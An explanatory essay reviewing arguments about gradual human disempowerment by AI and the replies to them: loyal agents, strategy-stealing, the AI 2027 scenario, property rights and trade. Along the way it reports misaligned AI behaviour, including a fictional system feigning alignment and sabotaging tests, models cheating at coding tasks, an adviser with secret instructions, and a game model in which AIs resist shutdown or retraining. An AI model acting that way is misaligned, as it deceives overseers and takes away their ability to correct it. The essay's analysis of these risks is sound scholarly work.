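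AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas, and they might keep an idea circulating whether or not it benefits people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. People have since used a few lines of prompting to get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But a capable model can imitate almost any well-documented character, so this is weak evidence for a new kind of cultural evolution.

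AI systems can offer unlimited patience and affection at any hour, which most people cannot get from other people. Someone who takes advice, news and comfort from an AI will probably absorb some of its assumptions too. Duvenaud notes that people who want to shape opinion on a controversial topic used to fight over Wikipedia and now have reason to fight over how ChatGPT frames it. Kulveit and colleagues don't think a world full of AI companions is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer their own culture if it started to go wrong.

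### Why each loss makes the next one easier

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread harm as well as keep each in check. Governments now often regulate companies, and public opinion often restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes. AI companies that grow rich by replacing workers could likewise spend some of that wealth to make replacement legal and socially acceptable.

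Attempts to protect people in one area can also leave them more exposed in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. This replaces lost wages, but it makes citizens depend on a government they no longer fund. The government can threaten to cut their payments, and they can't put pressure on it by refusing to work. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. And if citizens gain more direct control over the government through extra votes and referendums, its decisions will depend more on what AI-made culture has persuaded them to believe.

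This is a strong objection to single remedies, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them, such as an income that comes from assets citizens own outright and that no minister can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit slows growth, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

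### From losing influence to losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people stay well off, perhaps richer than anyone today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Some Indigenous artists and cultural organisations now reach more people than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich.

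Competition for resources that growth cannot easily multiply, above all land and energy, links the two. Duvenaud first expects a long, comfortable period of cheap goods and excellent services, while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually machines and people need the same land or energy, and the machines' owners, or the machines themselves if the law lets them own property, can pay more.

A rising income doesn't protect people if prices rise faster. Suppose a household spends 5 percent of its income on energy, its income grows by 3 percent a year, and demand from machines raises the price of energy by 10 percent a year. After 30 years, the same amount of energy takes 36 percent of its income. After 46 years, it costs more than the household's entire income, even though that income has almost quadrupled. These growth rates are invented, and AI might make energy cheaper for a long time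 by building better power stations, but the example shows that people could lose their livelihood without anyone taking their money.

Wiblin objected that Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space, so people could surely reach an agreement to keep part of it. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government that values monkeys can protect the forest, but without one, somebody will always live next to the last patch of trees and gain by clearing it. Property taxes could displace people in a similar way, as they already push some older owners out of large houses.

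He thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which could itself lock in a bad outcome. AI should make coordination easier over time while people's influence declines, so the result depends on whether people still have enough influence to shape an agreement when one becomes possible. This makes the case for absolute disempowerment weaker than the case for relative disempowerment. People could lose most of their say just because institutions stopped needing them. To lose their livelihood as well, they would have to be outbid for necessities, with nobody willing and able to protect them.

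### Early evidence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also helped write the original argument. The paper counts a person as disempowered if talking to the AI leaves them with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the paper mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment.

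The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out purely technical ones, had the model Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest, and checked its ratings against human judgements. If a user with common symptoms feared a rare disease and Claude suggested seeing a doctor, the potential for distorted beliefs was "none". If Claude simply confirmed the diagnosis, it was "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

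| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions were the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common at the other levels. Typically, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user sent it. Some users regretted this and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 9.5 percent showed some potential for disempowerment and about 0.6 percent showed signs that it had occurred.

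This is far from the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone who lets Claude write a message to an ex-partner still has a job and a vote, and can stop using Claude. Sharma and colleagues describe the larger scenario as more permanent and structural, and suggest one way that cases like this could lead to it. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work without AI. If those teams' work reflects human values less faithfully, important work will drift away from what people want even while people nominally do it. The study doesn't measure whether this is happening.

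Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to other conversations. Their approval fell below average when they appeared to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that weren't really theirs, but not when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A company that trains its assistant on users' immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic cannot say whether people's behaviour changed or just the mix of people who send ratings.

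Other researchers have looked for effects on culture as a whole. At the July 2025 workshop, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University spoke about loops in which a language model's output influences what people write and believe, entrenching a belief or practice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models such a loop mathematically. The model learns from people, and people learn from the model. People trust its answers too much because they treat them as independent evidence, when the answers partly repeat what people already thought. Everyone grows more confident, and a false belief can become entrenched across a population. Simulations produced this result, and diversity fell before the final lock-in.

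The same work also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the variety of concepts in them fell when new versions of the model came out. It describes this as partial support. The fall could also mean that people used the new versions for different tasks, and it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs outside the chat changed.

Speech is harder to explain in that way, because nobody dictates what people say in spontaneous conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people have begun to use words typical of language models when they speak. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds a "moderate" and selective shift in unscripted English, but notes that many of these words may already have been spreading and that showing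 causation needs more evidence. Adopting a model's vocabulary is also a much smaller change than adopting its values.

To test the economic claim, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. A lasting fall in labour's share to far below 60 percent would be strong evidence for it. Job losses in one occupation or age group would be weaker evidence, since earlier automation also destroyed particular jobs while people found work elsewhere.

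### Whether people would notice and stop it

Voters who see their influence slipping away might still fail to protect it. Duvenaud argues that people often fail to prevent things they can all see coming, such as the First World War or the slow growth of bureaucracy inside companies. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind countries that don't, so its voters would need other countries to act too. His main hope is that loyal AI advisers would help people organise, though he doubts that governments would let citizens have advisers good enough to organise against them.

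His examples show that coordination can fail, but not how often it does. Timing may be the harder problem, because voters have the most power early on, when their loss of relative power looks like prosperity. By the time they are alarmed, they may have little power left.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that governments would focus on visible crises and neglect slow, structural risks, a pattern called policy myopia. Sahoo expects AI-run information systems to amplify whatever attracts attention, leading governments to devote their money and experts to emergencies. Specialists in prevention would leave, officials who no longer understood the problems would delegate more decisions to AI, and the AI systems would keep applying values that their designers had fixed years earlier.

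Sahoo's mathematical model tracks *C*, people's capacity to contest what AI systems recommend:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If people delegate every decision and never use their capacity, it falls by 17 percent a year, and under 4 percent is left after 18 years. The model reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years with these values, after 8 to 12 years with higher ones, and after 40 to 50 years with lower ones. Sahoo concludes that people will reach this point, though the date is uncertain.

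That conclusion follows from the form of the equation. Nothing in it adds capacity, so capacity can only stay level or fall, whatever values one chooses. Real institutions also hire and train people, and sometimes rebuild what they have neglected. As evidence that they often don't rebuild, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered after the financial crisis. But Sahoo also says that prevention made up about 86 percent of all federal spending before the crisis, which can't be right because total spending ran to trillions of dollars. Even if the decline is real, most of it probably has nothing to do with AI. Sahoo's account is best read as a hypothesis about how governments might lose the ability to respond, and its dates deserve little weight.

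### Whether fast progress would overtake it

An intelligence explosion might leave no time for this gradual loss of influence. A misaligned AI system, or a small group of people with obedient AI systems, could seize control while most people still have jobs and meaningful votes.

This loss of influence could be gradual, in the sense that no single event removes people from power, and still take less than a lifetime. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

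Duvenaud thinks a mixture of gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover is most likely. People would gradually lose their connection to the state until machines ran much of the military, and then a coup or something like it would quickly end their remaining influence. If he is right, gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it would leave people unable to resist a takeover, and measures against coups would do more good than the original argument suggests.

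### Whether society would stay passive

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios barely react to what is happening to them. By his account, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all only make matters worse. Past resistance to new technology is a reason to expect more of it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

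He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI, so a uniform global decline seems unlikely to him. People may also act before AGI arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of AGI alone changes society enough to redirect how AI develops, which means that people who take warnings of decline seriously could prevent it.

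Jedlička is right that the original argument gives conflict too little room. Revolution comes up mainly in the claim that AI-equipped security forces could stop one. But his examples are less encouraging than they seem. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed people to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that hold back grow poorer and weaker than the rest.

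Jedlička's critique therefore suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. It also suggests that the next few years matter more, because strikes and votes work best while employers and governments still depend on the people who take part. Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

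## The case that loyal AI can represent everyone's interests

The most common hopeful reply to these worries is that people don't need to be capable themselves if they have capable, loyal agents. If alignment succeeds, every person and institution could have a superhuman AI system that looks after their money, negotiates for them, and warns them about decisions they would regret. A pensioner's agent could read a 4,000-page tax bill overnight and tell her which clause would make her lose her house. Governments could ask their own agents how to avoid wars and arms races that nobody wants.

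Joe Carlsmith, who spoke at the July 2025 workshop, distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. He gives the example of a guard hired to protect children. The children can't fight, but they are safe because the guard can and whoever directs him cares about them. Similarly, people could lose every job to machines and still be secure if human values directed the machines. But the children don't direct the guard, so their safety depends on someone else continuing to care. Loyal AI would put people in a better position than the children only if people could direct it themselves.

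### Copying a rival's strategy

Loyal agents would be of little use if disloyal ones always beat them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Jessica Taylor had argued that people would then end up with 99 percent of the universe if they formed 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, because by symmetry every group would end up with as much as the AI.

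The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

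"Stealing" here only means copying. If an unaligned AI gets rich by designing better batteries, an aligned one can design the same batteries and pay the profits to its owner. Most ways of gathering resources work equally well whatever the resources are for. Christiano also thinks that a cautious civilisation loses little by expanding into space decades late, because the resources there change over billions of years.

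Some strategies only work for large groups. For example, preferring to do business with people who share one's values helps more when such people are common. A minority therefore can't always copy a majority's strategy, even though the majority can copy the minority's. Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true that one can act as if it were true and then study the exceptions.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

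Suppose one group holds 60 percent of the world's wealth and another holds 40 percent. If both grow by 20 percent a year, their shares never change. If the first group grows by only 19 percent a year, its share after *t* years is

60 × 1.19ᵗ / (60 × 1.19ᵗ + 40 × 1.20ᵗ)

This falls to about 50 percent after fifty years, 39 percent after a hundred, and 22 percent after two hundred. The group still becomes about 6,000 times richer in the first fifty years, so its members might not notice the decline.

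A single loss does much less damage. If the first group gives up a tenth of its wealth once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share drops to 57 percent and stays there. No economy could grow this fast for centuries, and the shares stop changing once growth stops, so how much the slower group loses depends on how long the growth lasts.

Rylan Schaeffer's notes on Carlsmith's talk, in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), list two things that could slow a group down. Aligned AI may take longer to build or cost more to run, and the group's values may hold it back, for example by forbidding some profitable actions. Better engineering could remove the first problem but not the second. There is a separate dispute over whether values that compete badly would lose out in the long run.

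### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and says how much most of them worry him.

| Exception | Why people might fall behind | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | They can build smart AI but not AI that shares their aims | The most important failure |
| Value drift over generations | Their descendants want different things | Worries him much less than other kinds of drift |
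| Misaligned institutions | Effective institutions may be easier to build around some values than others | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | A rival can threaten them with a plague or destroy ecosystems they need | Extreme defences would work but are almost certainly unnecessary |
| Persuasion as an attack | A rival can change what an AI's principal wants | Isolation would protect people but cost them a lot |
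| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values | More important than fragility |
| Bargaining | A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy | Unsure, but possibly a big deal |
| Recklessness | Rivals who don't mind destroying the world can take more risks | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | AI systems with explicit aims may find it easier to join forces | Probably not a big problem |
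| Simulations | Part of their influence may run through simulated civilisations | Strange, but not an obvious failure |
| Other preferences | They also care about the present and about how they get rich | Probably minor, though he isn't confident |

Under the last exception, if people devote only a tenth of their 99 percent to the long-run future and the AI devotes its whole 1 percent, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence (1 unit out of 10.9). Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could win some of it back by taxing savers.

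Threats are harder to deal with. Suppose 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 percent gain nothing by making the same threat, because they already hold almost everything and would lose it if the world were destroyed.

Serving a person can also be a handicap in itself. An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't need to keep any human alive, but if an AI aims to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can kill that person or persuade them to want something else. Christiano suggests that people could guard against manipulation by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but he recognises that they may be unwilling to.

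Several of his remedies, such as taxing savers or suppressing anyone who competes without scruples, require people to act together. He also points out that a large coalition can stop a harmful minority instead of having to copy it. An agent loyal to one person can't do this alone, so it matters a lot whether loyal agents would help their principals cooperate.

### Whether loyal agents could prevent a race

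In an online debate with Duvenaud, a critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people already own capital and that AI will make good representation cheap enough for small owners too. Owners who save can therefore expect to keep about the same fraction of wealth they start with, the critic reasoned, even if nobody coordinates. The critic did not think any exception to the strategy-stealing assumption would be fatal once everyone had an aligned superintelligent representative and protection against engineered diseases. That protection might take a year or two to build after AI became vastly superhuman.

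Duvenaud accepted that such agents might help people get out of races that everyone joins only because everyone else does. He thought people may be fine if coordinating is easy, but if it is very hard, they could clearly see that a race is bad for them and still join it.

The critic's own example of a race was heavy industry. By default, fusion-powered factories could release enough heat to boil the oceans, and anyone who refused to build them might fall behind. The critic thought that people could survive this fairly cheaply, and that sparing the oceans would delay growth by much less than a year, because industry could move into space. A delay causes a one-time loss, but that loss can be large. Someone who waits a year loses a sixth of their relative wealth if rivals grow by 20 percent a year, and half if rivals double every year.

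Duvenaud gave the example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so they give it muddled instructions. Factions keep competing to rewrite them, and the AI ends up helping one power structure grow while everyone else permanently loses influence. The critic agreed that aligning AI to a target badly at odds with humanity as a whole could be catastrophic.

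The critic's case is stronger for individual owners, and Duvenaud's is stronger for institutions. An owner usually has wishes that an agent can follow, but a government with disagreeing factions has no single set of wishes, and even a perfectly obedient AI can't settle what the government should want. The critic also defended a fairly bleak outcome, in which humans survive and keep control but wealth may be extremely unequal and most of the natural world may be gone.

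### Whether existing institutions would carry over

Scott Alexander's hopeful scenario relies less on ordinary people and more on existing institutions. AI companies publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. Alexander thinks future systems may follow these in the spirit the company intended, much as a good remote employee follows a job description. They would serve users, obey the law, and defer to a corporate board that the government would eventually join. Policymakers would then ask these systems how to reach the far future safely and get extremely good advice.

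Money and property would survive partly because the people in charge are rich and benefit from them, and partly because nobody would have time to replace them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that control over AI might be spread among many companies, their investors, people with index funds, and the suppliers of chips, electricity and robots. These groups might gain more by trading than by fighting over who is in control. He sees only a 20 percent chance that AI creates an underclass lasting more than a generation. He gives a 40 percent chance that life in 2100 will seem like utopia to the people living then, and a 20 percent chance that it would also seem like utopia to us.

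The most direct objection is that present models do not reliably follow their specifications, since many cheat at programming tasks. Critics add that companies wrote these documents for chatbots and left out most of what would matter for a system able to seize power. Alexander replies that his claim applies only if humanity survives. In that case, he argues, someone will have found a form of alignment that works, and he sees no reason why following a specification is less likely to be that form than any other.

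Others worry that a chief executive could quietly rewrite the specification. Alexander thinks this would require a conspiracy with alignment researchers and security staff, and compares it to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through fake medical errors. His critics imagine a series of small changes, each of which looks harmless to the employee who makes it. They also point out that a whole company could favour itself over the public without deceiving its own staff. The hospital comparison doesn't apply here, because employees often go along with things that benefit their employer at other people's expense.

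### What people without property would get

Keeping everyone's share of wealth fixed does nothing for people whose share is zero. A superhuman agent can bargain brilliantly, but it would have nothing to offer on behalf of a person who has no savings and whose work nobody needs.

People with modest savings could also see their share of wealth shrink. Suppose someone has $100,000, earns 20 percent a year on it, and lives on the $20,000. Her wealth stays the same while the economy grows by 20 percent a year, so after fifty years her share is about 1/9,100 of what it was. She can still buy whatever hasn't become more expensive, but she has almost no influence left over what happens. A billionaire who spends the same amount keeps almost all of his share. The critic's claim that owners keep their fraction therefore applies mainly to people rich enough to save nearly all their income.

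Alexander expects that if democracy survives mass unemployment, politicians will have to offer voters a way out of a permanent underclass. He thinks enough people own land or shares that their taxes and generosity could support the rest. This is plausible while votes still matter, and agents that explain policies and help people organise would make votes count for more. But the protection then comes from the political system, which loyal agents were supposed to help people keep.

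A commenter on *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* suspects that, as long as developers keep their present alignment targets, there is no better plan than Duvenaud's, which is to ask AI and hope property rights hold. The commenter thinks those targets will probably lead to a world without work in which "capital is the only thing that matters". Systems that serve whoever pays for them would serve people in proportion to their wealth. Equal representation would require somebody to give agents, or the money to run them, to people who can't pay.

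### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Alexander and colleagues describe such a path month by month in *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story. In one of its two endings, "slowdown", a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds in late 2027 that it can't trust its best system. The company gives up its lead over China and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read in plain English. Each trusted model then helps oversee a more capable one, and by April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4.

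An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls these systems. The whole committee must approve any change to the specification. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's notes that the systems give priority to orders from the committee, then to those from project leaders, then to those from other staff. All members can read records of one another's conversations with the most powerful models, so that nobody can get superhuman help in plotting against the rest.

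The United States and China sign a treaty that their AI systems can enforce. Both American parties promise a basic income to people who lose their jobs, and a few years later poverty has disappeared even in developing countries. Inequality soars, but everyone has enough. Anyone can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phone what to do with their life.

However, the adviser isn't fully loyal to its users, because it takes orders from someone else first. OpenBrain releases the first public version with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The later adviser tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". Users get good advice about their careers but perhaps bad advice about whether the committee has too much power, the subject on which they most need a representative of their own.

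The scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. Some members might prefer democracy and alert Congress, and if the committee were split, neither side could turn all the AI systems against the other. Members might instead seize power permanently, especially if they feared that investigators with superintelligent help would uncover their past crimes. If the public had honest AI, it would limit the committee's power because people could use it to find out who really runs the country. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they would count it as subverting democracy if the committee permanently denied people such AI in order to deceive them.

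Their notes also list decisions that no private agent can make for its user. These include who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds have, whether a person may make unlimited copies of their own mind, and whether people may use AI to convert their neighbours to an ideology. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal agent, the agents would disagree because their users do. They would still need a procedure for deciding, and whoever designed it would have a large say in the result. When the committee in the story asks an earlier model, Safer-3, whether the specification could balance everyone's interests equally, and who "everyone" is, it mostly avoids answering.

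Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they would not aim for it. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power", a gloomier account than the scenario's own. In 2026 the team published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040 to allow time to solve alignment and spread power widely. Larsen called the present course a "really scary status quo" in Axios' *First look* (2026).

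### Judging advice that nobody can follow

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, even honest advice doesn't always help. The President asks Safer-3 how to deal with China, and it sets out three strategies: hold back, race, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, although Safer-3 thinks it could reduce the remaining risk of losing control of its successors if it had more time.

Wei Dai raised a separate objection in the discussion under Christiano's essay, that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. An aligned AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will lose to an AI that has no user to hold it back, but if it overrides those mistakes, the user has to trust it without being able to check.

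Christiano answered that people can give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep it under their control, and leave the methods to the AI. A smarter AI would help train the system, so that it would know as much about useful resources as any unaligned rival. This might allow it to keep up with those rivals. But the user would still have to know whether they were really in control, and a sufficiently complicated set of companies and contracts could make that impossible to tell.

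Another participant distinguished plans that a person can understand from plans that a person can only evaluate with help from other AI systems. People already rely on this kind of evaluation. For example, a patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can get a second opinion or look up how the surgeon's earlier patients did. This works when results come quickly and other experts are independent. An AI that manages someone's savings builds up a record within a few years, but an AI that recommends a constitution to last for centuries has no such record, and its user can't wait to see how the constitution turns out.

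Second opinions could help if the advisers came from different developers and had different faults. *AI 2027* illustrates how such second opinions might fail. Safer-4, the American system, suspects that China's system, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats warn the Chinese government. Chinese officials suspect a trick, but they have older models build and run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the officials cannot tell who is right. DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4 a deal at China's expense.

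People would need to trust an adviser less if they favoured choices they could undo. Flexible influence has this advantage, because someone who keeps their resources and decides later doesn't have to accept a machine's view of what the resources are for. Wei Dai pointed out that this isn't enough if some decisions can't wait. In the meantime, AI systems may also change what people want. Near the end of the slowdown scenario, some people propose asking the latest model how humanity should live, and others reply that it could easily persuade humanity of anything. If so, finding its advice convincing would be no evidence that the advice was good. People would need to establish that the system was honest before asking it, using tests it couldn't pass by being persuasive.

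## The case that property rights and trade would protect humans

Duvenaud's best available plan ends with the hope that property rights hold, and some writers think this hope is well founded. They argue that people could be safe even among AI systems that don't care about them. People tend to mix up three claims here. The first is that people could live on what they own once their wages fall. The second is that AI systems would not attack people because they would gain more by trading with them. The third and boldest is that AI systems would leave human property alone even if people had nothing to sell, because seizing it would put their own property at risk.

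### Living on capital when wages fall

If AI did all the work, the income would go to whoever owned the chips, power stations, factories and land. Anyone who owned enough of these could live without working. At a return of 5 percent a year, an income of $30,000 requires savings of $600,000. Automation could plausibly raise returns, because new factories could run without workers. If the return rose to 20 percent, the same income would require only $150,000.

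But most people's main asset is their ability to earn wages. For a 25-year-old who expects to earn $50,000 a year for forty years, that ability is worth about $860,000 today, at an interest rate of 5 percent. Full automation would make it worthless, and nobody would owe her compensation. If she also had $10,000 in a pension fund, even a 20 percent return would bring in only $2,000 a year. When wages fall, capital income would therefore support only people who already own a lot. Everyone else would need another source of income, such as taxes on the owners.

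Wages might not start falling for a long time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, cite a consensus among economists that capital and labour are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. They also mention the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards whatever still needs slow human work as other goods get cheaper. For example, farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. Both effects could make people richer while AI takes over most tasks, but only as long as some valuable work still needs a person.

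### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their work even after AI became better at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

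In this example, Betty could charge at most $500 for her hour of work. If Alice could rent a copy of herself for $20 an hour, the copy would finish the return for $10, so Betty could charge no more than $10. She would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns, and Alice might still hire her, but Betty might not be able to live on the pay. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from some trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to eat.

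AI systems can copy themselves, so the cost of their time is mostly the cost of chips and electricity. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years, and uses 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour. It costs about 78 cents an hour to own and run. If it does the work of eight people, each person's hour of work can be replaced for about ten cents, and an employer who cared only about cost would pay a person no more than that. Someone who worked twelve hours a day would earn at most about $1.20. These numbers are invented, but any low enough price for machine work would limit wages in the same way.

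The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argues that human work would stay valuable because AI would always have more valuable work to do. If a chip that costs 78 cents an hour to run were so scarce that it rented for $160 an hour, doing one person's work by machine would cost $20 an hour, and people could earn up to that much. But the gap between running cost and rent would give everyone a strong reason to build more chips, and each new one would push the rent down. Wages would stay high only while demand for computing grew faster than supply. That could last for decades because chip factories are slow to build, but robots that can build factories would shorten that period.

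Whether trade protects humans also depends on which resources AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and it can pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, it does better to maintain the servers itself, because it uses less energy to do so than a person would. It then has an incentive to take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

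They hope that more capable AI would end the energy shortage, for example by inventing working fusion reactors. AI might do this, but it could just as easily end the chip shortage. Machines and people would then compete for land, which Duvenaud expects to happen eventually.

People could still work for one another if AIs had no use for their labour. Villagers with their own fields could go on growing food and cutting each other's hair. But they would need to keep those fields, even if a data centre company would pay far more for the land than farmers would. So whether people could live without wages from AI depends on whether they own anything and whether their property rights are upheld.

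### Why humans and AI systems might attack each other

Trade might also prevent war by giving both sides something to lose. To show how, Salib and Goldstein model a conflict between humans and misaligned AI systems that are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not to win without risk.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to its owner, who may delete or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to do this if, for example, the system's goals overlap with its own by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The system has good reason to resist, because deletion or retraining would stop it from achieving its current goals. Salib and Goldstein call both moves "attack", and the alternative is to ignore the other side. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, while AIs attack by doing anything that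 stops humans from pursuing their goals. A side that attacks tries to win permanently, because an opponent that survived could strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. Humans face the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

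Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The order follows from assuming that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. In a model where each side would rather leave a peaceful opponent alone, both could stay at peace without new laws, as long as they trusted each other.

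Threatening AIs with punishment would do little, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but humans would lose as much as the AIs gained. Suppose a one-sided attack gives humans a payoff of 5,000, and they hand 1,500 of it to the AIs in return for submitting. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no transfer works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to submit and this leaves humans with less than 3,000. The AIs would also know that humans would gain by withdrawing the right later.

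### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the private-law rights that companies already have. With contract rights, an AI could promise to design a vaccine in return for computing power, and either side could sue if the other broke the deal. Property rights would let it keep what it earned. Tort rights would let it sue anyone who damaged it, so nobody could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

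Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. If the trade goes through, each side ends up with 3. Without a court, each does best by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return. Since each expects the other to cheat, they don't trade, and each ends up with 1. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, a cheater ends up with 2 instead of the 3 from trading honestly, so they trade.

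Humans and AIs could not enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser would have no court left in which to sue. But they could make many small contracts to trade, and each side could keep gaining from trade as long as neither attacked. If each trade earns each side 3, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than 5,000, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

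| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

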